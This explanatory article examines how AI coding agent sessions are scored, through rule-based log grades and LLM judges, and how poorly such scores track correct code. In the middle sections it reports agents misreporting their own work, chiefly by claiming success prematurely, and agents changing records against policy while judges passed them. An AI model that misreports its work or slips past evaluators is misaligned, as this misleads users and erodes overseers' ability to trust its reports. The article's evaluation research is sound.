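# Quality scores for AI coding agent sessions, and whether they track correct code

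## What a session score is meant to measure

An AI coding agent is a language model that works on a software project through tools. It can search, read and change files, run commands and read their output. A scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools, manages how much of the earlier work the model can see, and carries out its actions. A session is one continuous piece of work by the agent, from the user's request to the end of the log, and a session score is a number or grade for that work. Most scores come from the log, because it exists whether or not anyone tests the code. The score is meant to measure quality, which can mean at least four different things, only one of which is correct code.

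### The session and its log

Suppose a user tells an agent that an invoicing program's monthly report leaves out invoices from the last day of the month. The agent searches for the report function, opens the file and changes "before" to "on or before" in a date comparison. It runs the project's tests, which stop on a syntax error because the edit dropped a bracket. The agent fixes the line and runs the tests again. Eleven pass and one fails, on a yearly total that shares a helper function with the monthly report. The agent changes the helper, all twelve tests pass, and it reports that the bug is fixed. The user objects that another program depends on the helper. The agent restores it and makes the change in the report file instead. The tests pass on the fourth run, and the session ends.

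The log of this session holds messages (the user's two and the agent's replies), tool calls with their exact arguments, and the output each tool returned. The tool calls of special interest are edits, which change files, and test runs, which are commands whose output a simple program can search for failures. *Session Management*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its agent Claude Code, describes a text file with one message or event per line. These files are unencrypted, and Anthropic warns that a password printed by a command ends up in them, so computing scores across a company means collecting sensitive material. Other agents use other formats. The *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* from Harbor, a framework for running agents on test tasks, is an attempt at a common format.

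Researchers call the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and the environment's responses a trajectory, and one attempt at one task a run. On a benchmark, the same task may have many runs. In real sessions, users keep adding requests. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides 38,241 real conversations into 151,837 segments, or about four per conversation. Each segment runs from a user's request to the point where the agent declares itself finished. A single score for a whole conversation therefore combines pieces of work that may have gone quite differently.

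### Four meanings of quality

Code is correct if it does what the user needed and breaks nothing else. It is maintainable if other programmers can read it, change it and keep working with it. Work is efficient if it takes little time, computing and money, and an interaction is smooth if the user does not have to correct the agent, interrupt it or repeat instructions. The invoicing session was moderately efficient and not quite smooth. Its log is not enough to tell whether the code is correct.

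METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) shows that correct code is not always maintainable. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes to their code written by AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' own inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already merged). Style and repository standards explain part of this, but the maintainers also marked some changes as failing to fix the bug or breaking other code, so the tests missed some correctness problems too.

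Successful runs vary widely in efficiency. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, compare two runs on the same task in Pygments, a library that colours source code. Both pass the tests, but one takes 36 steps and the other takes 73, many of them spent interrupting and killing stuck commands. A score based on repeated commands would differ sharply between these two runs, which is appropriate if its designers want to measure efficiency.

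How smooth a session feels is a weak guide to whether its code is correct. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025) collected star ratings from users of the OpenHands agent. The ratings correlated at only 0.117 with whether code went to the shared repository, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven benchmarks, yet users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task. An agent can also make a session feel smooth by misreporting its work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly pushed back. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by claiming success too early.

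There is some evidence that agents that do well on one measure of quality also do well on others, which would make the choice of what a session score means less important. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) rates the end result, obedience to instructions, avoidable mistakes, tool use and pleasantness separately, alongside formal checks such as tests. Across 15 agent systems, every pair of measures correlated positively. The formal checks correlated at 0.66 with pleasantness and at 0.40 with tool use, though with only 15 systems, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.40. The figures also compare averages for whole systems, so they don't show whether the more pleasant of two sessions with the same agent is also the one with working code.

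### Process signals and outcome checks

A process signal is a feature of how the agent worked. In the invoicing session, the signals include five edits (three of them to a file the agent had already changed), four test runs (two of which went badly), one correction from the user, and a clean test run at the end. Such signals are simple to extract. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) uses fixed text patterns to sort every action in a log into one of 13 types. A clean edit, an edit followed by a syntax error, a second edit to the same file and a failed test run each get their own symbol.

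An outcome check examines what the session produced. It may be a human review, a later defect report, or a set of hidden tests, which the agent could neither see nor change. The agent could read and edit the twelve tests in the invoicing project, so they do not count as hidden, and when it ran them, that was a process signal.

The difference matters because the log can leave out facts that determine whether the fix is correct. Suppose real invoices carry a time of day, while the invoices in the twelve tests carry only a date. The program takes "on or before the 31st" to mean midnight at the start of the 31st, so an invoice from 3 p.m. that day is still missing from the report. A hidden test with an afternoon invoice would catch this error. An identical log could have come from a project whose invoices have no times, where the fix is correct.

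Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends grading what an agent produced rather than the path it took, because agents often find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee. This works when somebody has written tests for the task, but in ordinary use nobody has. Anthropic lists the lack of ground truth for grading as a weakness of monitoring live systems. Other evidence that could replace tests is scarce. Of the segments that Wang and colleagues extracted, 6% had a known merge decision (whether the project accepted the change) and 4% had a figure for code survival (the share of a session's lines that remain in the final merged change). In the system that Chen and colleagues studied, users rated about 5% of interactions, and the users who gave ratings tended to send more messages than those who did not.

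Defects are also slow to appear. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (Patel, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a change to pytest, a widely used testing tool, that passed its tests and its review. Twenty-three days after the merge, users reported that it broke projects set up with the package manager conda. The paper collects 212 such changes and their later repairs, with a median gap of 88 days between change and repair. Because it includes only defects that were eventually repaired, it can't show how often defects occur, but it does show how long a team might wait to learn that a change was wrong. In 129 of the 212 cases, the defect produced a wrong result without crashing, and defects of this kind are the least likely to show up in a session log.

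So teams turn to process signals because they are available for every session on the same day. But these signals can miss failures. Tang and colleagues point out that a user who silently discards the agent's output, or fixes the code by hand, leaves no complaint in the conversation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, but it may lack sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, because logs enter the collection only along with committed code. A language model rated the collected sessions' success at an average of 73.2 out of 100. If missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each deserved a zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

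### What people use the scores for

How much this matters depends on how the score is used. The least demanding use is finding sessions to read. Baumann and colleagues inspected the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings and found mostly early interruptions by the user and work unrelated to the request. This use only requires bad sessions to be more common among the lowest-rated sessions than elsewhere, and a wrong pick wastes a few minutes of reading. They warn against taking the ratings at face value for anything beyond this.

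When scores are used to compare two tools or two teams, random errors in single scores average out over many sessions, but an error that consistently favours one side does not. An agent that runs the tests after every edit will log more failed tests than one that runs them once at the end, so a score that counts failures will be lower for the more careful agent. Differences in the tasks can also bias a comparison, which is why Chen and colleagues assigned each new conversation at random to one version of the agent. They also trained a model to predict missing ratings, and its predictions were still useful even though they correlated at only 0.29 with real ones. Ratings alone put the advantage of Claude Sonnet 4 over Claude 3.7 Sonnet between −3.95% and 11.78%. Adding the predictions, with a correction for their errors estimated from the real ratings, narrowed this to between 1.99% and 8.06%.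 The method is valid only because of the real ratings, which measure satisfaction. Teams are not assigned their work at random. Thoughtworks' *Measuring collaboration quality with coding agents* (2026), a recommendation from a software consultancy, favours measures such as first-pass acceptance and rework after merging, and advises tracking them for teams and not for individuals.

A third use is choosing among several attempts at one task. The evidence for this use has to come from comparing successful and failed runs on the same task. A score that only reflects how easy a task is can predict success well across a whole benchmark, but it can't help choose between attempts. Wang and colleagues tested this use with a critic, a model trained to predict from a trajectory whether the work succeeded. On the SWE-bench runs where reranking was possible, picking the attempt the critic scored highest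 out of eight raised the solve rate by 15.9 percentage points over picking one at random.

A score used to select training data can get many individual runs wrong, as long as the selected set is better as a whole, which can be tested by training a model on it. Li and colleagues took runs that had all passed their tests, ranked them by process signals alone, and trained the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on different sets of 1,024 runs. The model solved 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified when trained on the top-ranked runs, 24.8% with a random set, and 21.8% with the bottom-ranked runs. They trained each version once, so some of the difference may be luck. The result suggests that higher-ranked passing runs make better training data, but because every run in the pool had passed, it doesn't show that the ranking can distinguish passing runs from failing ones.

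Deciding what to review is the most demanding use of a score, at least if nobody looks at the code when the score is high. The team then needs to know what percentage of high-scoring sessions produce wrong code, including defects that surface months later. A less demanding approach is to review the code anyway and use the session log to guide the review. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) gives the session log to a separate reviewing agent as a source of leads to defects that remain in the code.

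### AUC and calibration

Most studies report how well a score ranks sessions, usually as AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Take five sessions. Three ended in correct code and scored 90, 70 and 40. Two ended in faulty code and scored 60 and 30. Matching every success with every failure gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. The successes at 90 and 70 each beat both failures, which makes four pairs in the right order. The success at 40 beats the failure at 30 and loses to the one at 60. Five pairs of six are right, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

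The AUC calculation uses only the order of the scores. If the successes scored 99, 98 and 96 and the failures 97 and 95, the AUC would still be 0.83, even though every session would have at least 95 points and two of the five would be wrong. AUC therefore does not test whether a score is calibrated, meaning that it can serve as a probability, with about 90% of the sessions that score 90 turning out correct. AUC also does not depend on how common success is. If each of the three successes were counted twice, ten of the twelve pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would still be 0.83, but the share of correct sessions would rise from 60% to 75%.

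Something very similar happens in Li and colleagues' data. Their score ranked the passing run above a failing run on the same task in 73.2% of pairs, a within-task version of AUC. They also sorted 413,278 records into ten equal bands by score, and the share that passed the tests rose steadily from 54.1% in the lowest band to 86.9in the highest. But the number of records exactly equals the number of unique runs in the collection (258,134) plus the number of passing runs (155,144), which implies that every passing run was counted twice. Counting each run once would lower the pass rates to about 37% in the lowest band and 77% in the highest. This correction doesn't affect how well the score ranks runs, but it changes the percentages a team would need to decide which reviews to skip. If a team accepted every patch in the highest band without review, nearly one in four of those patches would have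 failed the tests.

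## Grades computed by fixed rules from session logs

Many session scores come from programs that search a log for a fixed list of events and subtract points for each one they find. Such a score needs no training data or second language model and takes almost no compute. A developer who disagrees with a grade can often see which events lowered it. The designers choose the events and the points, usually by judgement, so the score is only as good as their idea of which sessions produce correct code.

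### A complete formula

agtrace, a tool for inspecting agent logs, has a scoring rule short enough to give in full. In agtrace's *analysis.rs*, the source file that contains the rule, every session starts at 100 points and loses 10 for each finding, down to a minimum of zero:

score = max(0, 100 − 10 × number of findings)

Three checks produce the findings. One adds a finding for every turn in which at least one tool call failed, so a single failure counts the same as twenty in the same turn. Another checks for loops, adding a finding when three turns in a row use the same kinds of tool in the same order, and one more for each further turn that matches. It ignores what the tools were used on, so three turns that each edit a different file count as a loop. The last check adds a finding for every tool call that takes more than 10 seconds.

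The code labels failed calls "critical" and the other findings "warning", but these labels don't affect the score, and a slow command lowers it as much as a turn full of errors. If a project's tests take 12 seconds, each test run lowers the score by 10 points, and ten runs bring it to zero even if every test passed. The person running agtrace also chooses which checks to apply, so a session full of failed commands can still score 100 if only the loop check is on.

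### A wrong fix that scores 100

This formula can rank two sessions in the wrong order, as shown by the invoicing bug from the previous section, in which invoices carry a time of day. The example assumes that all three checks are on, each user message starts a new turn, and the log marks a failing test run as a failed tool call.

In Session A, the agent changes "before" to "on or before" and runs the existing tests, which pass in four seconds. It reports that the bug is fixed, but an invoice from 3 p.m. on the 31st is still missing.

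In Session B, the agent first looks at some real invoices and notices the times. It writes a test with an afternoon invoice and runs it to confirm that it fails. It then changes the comparison to "before the 1st of the next month", and the test passes. As a further check, it produces three old reports from a copy of the company's database, and each takes 14 seconds. The user asks for the same fix in the quarterly report, and the agent again starts with a failing test.

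| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns with a failed tool call | 0 | 2 |
| Repeated tool sequences | 0 | 0 |
| Calls over 10 seconds | 0 | 3 |
| Score | 100 | 50 |
| Afternoon invoices on the last day | missing | included |

All of Session B's deductions come from testing, and Session A avoided them by testing less. Session A has no findings to penalize, so changing the penalties can't put Session B ahead. The formula would have to award points for something, such as a test that failed before the edit and passed after it. The two sessions are invented, so they can't show how often such reversals happen in practice, but nothing in them is unusual. Many programmers reproduce a bug with a failing test before they fix it.

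### Health grades and context grades

AgentsView, an application for browsing the logs of many coding agents, added a more elaborate grade in April 2026, according to its *Releases*. Its *Usage Guide* describes a number and a letter grade with up to three components: the session's outcome, the health of its tool calls, and context pressure, which is how close the agent came to the limit on how much text its model can take in. A panel shows which components contributed and the deductions, but the guide doesn't list how many points each deduction takes off. If a session has too little usable data, the panel shows no score, which is better than agtrace's default of 100 for a session with no findings.

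For the outcome component, AgentsView uses the log to sort sessions into completed, errored, abandoned and unknown. "Completed" therefore describes how a session ended, not whether its code works, and Session A would look completed. The dashboard also compares average scores between agents and between projects, but the optional components make these averages harder to interpret, because one session's 85 may reflect all three components and another's only one.

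Token Optimizer is a tool for reducing the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) an agent uses. Its documentation page *Quality scoring* describes two composite scores. Resource Health covers how full the context is, how often the agent has condensed it, and how many tokens have been wasted. Session Efficiency covers stale reads, bloated tool results, "decision density" and "agent efficiency", and is meant to show whether the session is currently using its tokens well. Letter grades run from S for 90 points and above to F for scores below 40.

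All of these signals concern the state of the context or the use of tokens, which is what "quality" means in the score's name. The score could plausibly be linked to correct code, since an agent that has lost track of earlier instructions may make more mistakes. The documentation claims that quality holds steady and then drops sharply as the context fills, with degradation starting at 50% and becoming severe at 80%, but it gives no measurements to support these thresholds. Even if they are right, a short session with a wrong fix would keep its top grade because it uses little of the context.

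In the release notes for Token Optimizer v5.6.6, the developer reports that the score could rise while the context was getting worse, because three signals with a combined weight of 48% were ratios calculated over the whole session. For example, if 10 of the first 50 operations were stale reads, the rate was 20%. After 150 more operations without any, the rate fell to 5% and the score improved, although the ten outdated copies were still in the context. The developer first limited the ratios to the last 20 operations, then in v5.6.7 split the score into Resource Health, which could rise only if the agent condensed its context, and Session Efficiency, which could rise or fall.

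Token Optimizer used to remind the agent to keep its output short only when the quality score was below 75. According to the notes for v5.11.64, scores fell that low only after a session had already degraded, so most users never saw the reminder. The developer later dropped the score from the condition, and the reminder now depends only on how full the context is. If nearly all ordinary sessions score above 75, the grade's narrow range also makes it hard to tell good ones from bad ones.

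### What triggers each signal

Failed tool calls are the most widely used signal. agtrace reads an error flag stored with each tool result, but such a flag can mean different things in different logs. The search command grep returns the same status when it finds nothing as many programs return when they fail, so an agent using it to check that an old function name is gone may appear to have made an error. Detection also depends on the program that reads the log. Version 0.39.0 of AgentsView corrected how it recognises failed calls by the agent OpenCode. Before such a correction, differences in agents' average scores partly reflect how well the tool reads each agent's log.

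Plano is software that sits between an application and the language models it uses. It scores conversations with agents of all kinds, starting at 50 points. Plano's *Signals* distinguishes failures caused by the agent, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist, from failures in the agent's environment, such as a timeout or a server that is down. The distinction helps in finding the cause of a problem, but both kinds of failure lower the score, so an agent that works around an unreliable server and produces correct code still loses points.

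Plano has three exact definitions of a loop: calling the same tool with identical arguments at least three times, calling the same tool with varying arguments at least three times, and alternating between tools (A, B, A, B) for at least three cycles. Ordinary programming can match all of them. An agent that checks three times whether a long build has finished makes identical calls. One that searches a project for three different function names varies the arguments, and one that repeatedly edits and tests in small steps alternates between two tools. A loop is bad when the agent learns nothing from each repetition, but these definitions cover only the calls, not their results.

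Repeated edits to one file are a related signal. A sample report from agentsesh, a log analyser, labels a file with 58 edits across four sessions "thrashed" and suggests splitting it up. An agent could make 58 edits because it kept getting the file wrong or because it was building a large feature in small steps. The same report treats attempts to edit a file before reading it as a critical problem and advises agents always to read first. If Token Optimizer's stale reads are copies of files that have since changed, an agent that follows this advice creates a stale read with every edit.

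Context pressure is easier to measure but just as hard to interpret. When the context is nearly full, the scaffold replaces most of it with a short summary, which is called compaction. Token Optimizer estimates that each compaction loses 60 to 70% of the conversation. Not all logs mark compactions, so a program may have to infer them. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that analyses coding-agent logs, looks for an input of at least 32,000 tokens that shrinks by at least 8,000 tokens and at least 25%, then stays smaller for several steps. SyFI TraceLab's *How many context compactions does a coding session undergo?* adds that the context slowly fills up again afterwards. A user who asks for a compaction between tasks will trigger this signal without losing anything important.

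The end of the log can mislead too. AgentsView marks a Claude Code or Codex session as "unclean", with a red dot, if its last message contains a tool call without a result and nothing has happened for more than an hour. This rule is meant to catch crashes, but it can also flag a session that succeeded. For example, an agent may start a local web server so that the user can look at a repaired page. The command keeps running for as long as the server does, so if the user sees that the page works and closes the terminal, the log can end with a tool call that has no result.

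Plano counts phrases such as "this doesn't work" as signs of frustration, but in a coding session the first message is often a complaint about the program, written before the agent has done anything. Corrections count against a session if they make up more than 30% of the user's messages, so one correction is enough if the user sends three messages or fewer. But in the original invoicing session, the user's single objection improved the code by stopping the agent from breaking another program.

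Patterns applied to the agent's own words are just as fragile. *CURA* (2026) studies agents that operate a computer and treats sixteen fixed patterns as signs that an agent is changing course. The patterns include "instead of", "alternative" and "too slow". The sentence "I'll use a set instead of a list" matches, although the agent may be following its original plan. *CURA* acknowledges that the patterns work only for English and for one style of writing, so a new model that phrases things differently could change the signal even if it works the same way.

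### Grading by commits and tests

The agentsesh package originally graded sessions on process, but its author dropped those grades. According to the package's description, "Sessions that score high on 'process quality' ship less." The author writes that a test showed this. The package now grades sessions by commits (saved sets of code changes), test results, rework and how often the agent got stuck. In a sample report, a session with 312 tool calls, three errors, eleven commits and 398 passing tests earns 90 points and an A.

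If the claim is right, it is a serious problem for every tool described so far. But the package's description doesn't include the number of sessions, a correlation or a definition of the old process grade. AgentSesh's repository refers readers to a book, *Practices for Agents*, for the research. Without the missing details, readers can't judge how strong the result is or whether the comparison was fair.

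One reason to doubt this is that session length alone could produce the same pattern. A long session spent building a feature collects both errors and commits, while a short one spent reading code has few chances to fail and usually no reason to commit anything. With a formula like agtrace's, the short session may score 100 and the long one 70. Across many such sessions, high scores will go with few commits, even if errors have no effect on the quality of the work. Data from Jellyfish, a company that sells engineering analytics, make this explanation plausible. Its *AI Agent Autonomy* reports an average of 0.020 commits per turn among the shortest 90% of Claude Code turns and 0.404 among the longest 0.1%. A fair test would compare sessions of similar length on similar work.

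Commits are also a poor measure of correct code. In the sample profile published with sesh, 32 of 93 sessions produced commits. The profile lists 12 sessions as built and tested, 20 as built and untested, and 46 as built but uncommitted. The first two groups add up to 32, so most of the sessions with commits appear to have been untested. Test results help, but the agent can see and change these tests. If the agent in Session A had committed its wrong fix, the session would have had a commit, passing tests, no rework and no moment of being stuck, so nothing would have lowered its sesh grade.

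### Errors in the gptme agent's grader

The most detailed public account of a commit-based grade going wrong comes from Bob, an agent built with the open-source tool gptme. A program gives each of Bob's sessions a grade between 0 and 1. The system uses these grades to decide which models, instructions and kinds of work to favour in future, so errors in the grades change what the agent does next. It chooses by Thompson sampling, a method that mostly picks options with a good record but sometimes tries the others.

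*Beyond Commit Counting* (Bob, 2026) describes the original grade as roughly the number of commits minus a penalty for errors. A session spent reviewing someone else's code scored no better than one that did nothing. The program also counted the same commit two or three times, because output from background tasks piled up across several tool calls and repeated the commit in the log. Counting each commit's unique identifier only once fixed this. Because the program searched for text, it also recorded a merge when the merge command appeared only in a comment.

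The new version gives credit for other kinds of progress, measured in commits. Submitting a change for review counts as 1.2 commits, getting it merged as 1.5, repairing a failed automated build as 0.8 and closing an issue as 0.4. These weights reflect the designer's view of how much each event is worth, and a merged change counts as 1.5 even if it introduces a bug.

*818 Sessions Penalized for Doing Nothing Wrong* (2026), published on the same blog six weeks later, describes a problem that the new weights had not solved. In monitoring sessions, the agent only checks whether any code reviews or failed builds need attention, and it should stop if none do. The grader gave 0.25 to any session that used tools but produced no commits, file changes or GitHub activity, so a session that correctly found nothing to do got the same grade as one that attempted real work and failed. The selection method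 then began to avoid monitoring sessions.

The post's headline figure is probably too high, though. It counts 818 sessions that lasted less than a minute, with an average grade of 0.14, and describes them all as clean checks that found nothing. But the post also says that a clean check got 0.25 and that the lowest grade, 0.10, went to sessions that used no tools. If the published rule produced all the grades, an average of 0.14 means that no more than about 30% of the 818 were clean checks. Most of the others must have done nothing or run into errors, so they deserved a low grade.

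The repair raises the grade to 0.35 for sessions without errors in categories such as monitoring, research and social media, where no commit is expected. Four test cases confirmed that the program now returns the intended grades, but not that those grades are accurate. A monitoring session that overlooks a broken build and stops without an error also gets 0.35. Someone has to check whether there was work to do before a session can be credited with correctly finding none.

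### Published checks against outcomes

agtrace's scoring code, AgentsView's guide and Token Optimizer's documentation report no comparison of scores with hidden tests, code reviews or later defects. agentsesh claims a comparison with shipping but doesn't show the data. That leaves Plano and the gptme grader, whose makers have published small or indirect checks.

Plano reports that 82% of the conversations chosen with its signals were informative, compared with 54% of those chosen at random. The conversations came from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests. This supports using the signals to find sessions worth reading, the least demanding of the uses described earlier. It doesn't show that low-scoring sessions contain wrong answers, because an informative conversation may be a success or a failure. Plano's documentation lists real outcomes and factual correctness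 among the things its signals don't capture.

Bob compared the gptme grader's new grades with its own impression of 35 past sessions, then tested the grader on ten sessions that Bob had already labelled good or bad. The five good sessions scored between 0.40 and 0.84 and the five bad ones between 0.10 and 0.25, which gives an AUC of 1.0. Random scores would separate two groups of five this cleanly only once in 252 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But in the bad sessions the agent was stuck, blocked or going in circles. Such sessions produce little, so a grade that counts output can easily pick them out. None of the ten labels came from testing the code, and the bad group included no session like Session A, in which the agent quickly finishes and commits incorrect work.

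Behavioural signals can still be useful. *CURA* found that several of them distinguished true from false claims that a job was finished better than the model's own token probabilities, a common measure of its confidence. It tested individual signals in computer-use agents, each against a known outcome. The weighted totals in the tools above have had no such test.

Any test of these totals would also apply only to the version tested. Token Optimizer's score changed meaning in two successive releases, so a team that plotted its scores across that period might have seen a shift with no change in its agents' work. dot-agents' *scoring* (2026), a package that grades agent runs by fixed rules, addresses this by giving the rules a version number that its developers must raise with every rule change.

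## Ratings given by a language model that reads the session

A language model can often use the surrounding text to tell a complaint about a bug from a complaint about the agent, which a program that searches a log for fixed patterns can't do. Many newer session scores therefore come from an LLM judge, a language model that reads a session and rates it against written criteria. Judges describe what happened in a session well, but they are much less accurate at telling whether the code works when they can only read it.

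### From transcript to number

DX, a company that sells data about software teams to their managers, explains its score in DX's *Agent Experience Score*, a documentation page. When a session ends, DX scrubs the transcript (cleans it of sensitive material) and passes it to a separate model, so the coding agent doesn't grade itself. The model gives three ratings from 1 to 5, each with a comment that points to evidence in the session. Requirements covers whether the goal was clear and the opening context useful. Steering covers whether the user's later messages helped, and scope covers whether the work stayed within a sensible boundary. The session score is their mean:

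score = (requirements + steering + scope) / 3

Ratings of 5, 4 and 3 give a score of 4. A manager can then view the mean, the median or a chosen percentile for a team.

In *SaaSBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build business software, a program asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 for each rating. The prompt tells the model to reply only with a score and a brief explanation in a fixed format, then gives it the rubric (the written criteria) and the evidence, such as a list of files or a picture of a web page. The program extracts the score and lowers it if it exceeds the maximum. If the program can't read the reply, it leaves that rating out of both the points earned and the points available. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), a judge agent first collects evidence several times for each dimension, then rates that dimension from 0 to 2. Experts weighted the three groups of dimensions at 50%, 35% and 15%,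 based on how much they thought each group mattered to users.

DX leaves a session unscored if the transcript is unreadable, contains too little evidence or is of an unsupported length, and it warns against treating a missing score as low or high. Missing scores can still bias a team's average. If the longest sessions go unscored and also fail most often, the average covers only the team's easier work.

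DX has also switched from having the agent rate its own session to using a separate model, so scores from before and after the switch aren't comparable. According to DX's *Introducing Agent Experience*, the agent did the rating at launch in April 2026 because DX thought it could best identify what had been missing from its instructions.

All three of DX's dimensions concern how people brief and guide the agent. DX warns customers not to use the score to grade code quality or rank employees, and lists correctness among the things the rubric doesn't measure. Session A from the previous section, in which the agent quickly made a wrong fix, could score close to 5 because the request was clear, the scope was narrow and nobody corrected the agent during the session.

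Larridin, another analytics company, mixes the two kinds of measure. Its *Agent Effectiveness* describes six equally weighted dimensions: prompt clarity, prompt quality, session steering, sophistication, verification discipline and task outcomes. The score is the mean of the available 1–5 ratings, converted to a 0–100 scale. Only the task outcomes dimension concerns what the session accomplished, so with all six rated, a drop from 5 to 1 on it lowers the mean rating by two thirds of a point.

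Larridin averages only the dimensions that the judge could observe, so a session can score higher when its failure goes unseen. Suppose a session gets 1 for its outcome and 5, 5, 4, 4 and 4 on the other dimensions, for a mean of 3.8. If the transcript ends before anyone discovers the failure, the outcome isn't rated and the mean rises to 4.4. It is safer to read the score as Larridin presents it, as a measure of skills observed in a session and not of an engineer's overall productivity.

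### Agreement with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by asking people to label the same sessions. Agreement is high when the answer is found in one place in the log. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) compared the labels that a judge and three human annotators gave to agents' actions, such as running tests or rereading an output file, in 200 trajectories. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.76 to 0.98. This is encouraging for systems that use a model to extract process signals, such as that of Wang and colleagues, in which a model labels 24 features in each segment.

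Questions about a whole session are harder for a language model to judge than narrow ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judges with the majority vote of three human annotators on 200 instances. The judges agreed well with the annotators on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read. They did worse at judging whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action from start to finish.

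Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested how accurately language models judge whether an agent met a requirement, using 843 yes-or-no checks of coding trajectories averaging 49,400 tokens. In one example, an agent rightly refuses to reveal the secret key for a payment service but quotes the hidden rule that forbids it. The judge wrongly concludes that the agent kept the rule hidden. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on requirements the agent met and on those it missed, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-5.4 reached 89.4%, close to the human reference of 90.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85.0%, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B reached 72.3%.

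A judge with 89.4% accuracy per check is more likely to make at least one mistake when the rubric is longer. If its errors were independent, it would get every item of a ten-item rubric right in only about a third of sessions.

Agreement of this kind is evidence of reliability, which means that a measurement comes out the same when it is repeated or when another rater makes it. Validity means that it measures what it is supposed to measure. A judge that agrees with people applies the rubric much as they do. That is enough for rating whether the agent ran the tests, but people can also be wrong about whether the code is correct. For example, a human and a judge could both conclude from Session A's log that the fix works when it doesn't.

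A language model judge can give consistent verdicts that often disagree with a check of the outcome. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had a judge assess 2,160 conversations between customers and airline or retail agents. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2% of conversations. People labelled some of the conversations, and in 11 of those the agent had changed the database against company policy, for instance by cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11, even when it was given the policy document.

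### Agreement with tests

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared judges' verdicts with test results on 8,743 patches (sets of code changes). The patches came from 35 versions of one coding agent, run with different models and settings on the same 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Each judge received the project's name, the bug report and the patch, and could not run anything. The percentages below are medians across the 35 versions.

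| Judge | Failing patches accepted | Passing patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

For a yes-or-no verdict, AUC is the average of the share of good patches accepted and the share of bad patches rejected. These medians correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.62, 0.60 and 0.69.

Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 70 are correct. At these rates, GPT-6 Sol would accept about 54 of the correct patches and 12 of the wrong ones, so 18% of the patches it accepted would be wrong. If every patch were accepted without a judge, 30% would be wrong. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the share would be about 25%, a small improvement given that the model has to read every patch.

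Some of the patches that failed the tests may be correct. Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, the maintainers' own fixes and had it re-examine a sample of the patches. It disputed the test result for 23% of the failing patches that most judges had accepted. Adjusting for such disputes lowered the average false acceptance rates by only two to four percentage points.

Judges also accepted the failures of stronger agents more often. On the same tasks, false acceptance was 21 to 26 points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. A team that tracks a judge's scores through a series of upgrades may therefore see improvement when there was none. When a high-effort successor replaced one configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini and 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol. Li found the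 same link between capability and false acceptance in eight configurations of OpenHands, a different agent.

Giving the judge a reference solution can instead make it too strict. In *LMR-BENCH* (2025), agents wrote code to reproduce published research on language models, and the judge compared it with a reference solution. The judge was less accurate than either unit tests or human reviewers. In nearly all its disagreements with the reviewers, it rejected code that they had accepted, because it put too much weight on how closely the code resembled the reference. Judges can also be swayed by how code is written or presented. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which judges abandoned correct verdicts after researchers rewrote the code without changing its meaning, and others in which judges changed their preference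 between two patches when researchers reversed the order.

### Judges that run the code

A judge with access to the project can check its assessment by running the code. Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) built such a judge from Claude Opus 4.5 in *SWE-Cycle*. It works in the agent's environment, where it reads the changes, runs tests, interprets the raw output and sometimes writes its own checks. On 113 code changes, its assessment matched human annotations 95.6% of the time. On 93 code changes where the judge and the benchmark's fixed test scripts disagreed, people sided with the judge in 94.6% of cases and with the scripts in 2.2%.

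That is a much better record than the patch-only judges have. Unlike them, though, this judge both runs the code and sees the project's official fix, which it uses to work out what a correct solution has to do. Without the official fix, the part of its score that comes from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points, which Guan and colleagues treat as inflation. A real session has no official fix. A judge could still have caught Session A's mistake by creating an invoice dated 3 p.m. on the 31st and running the report, but it would have had to think of that case itself.

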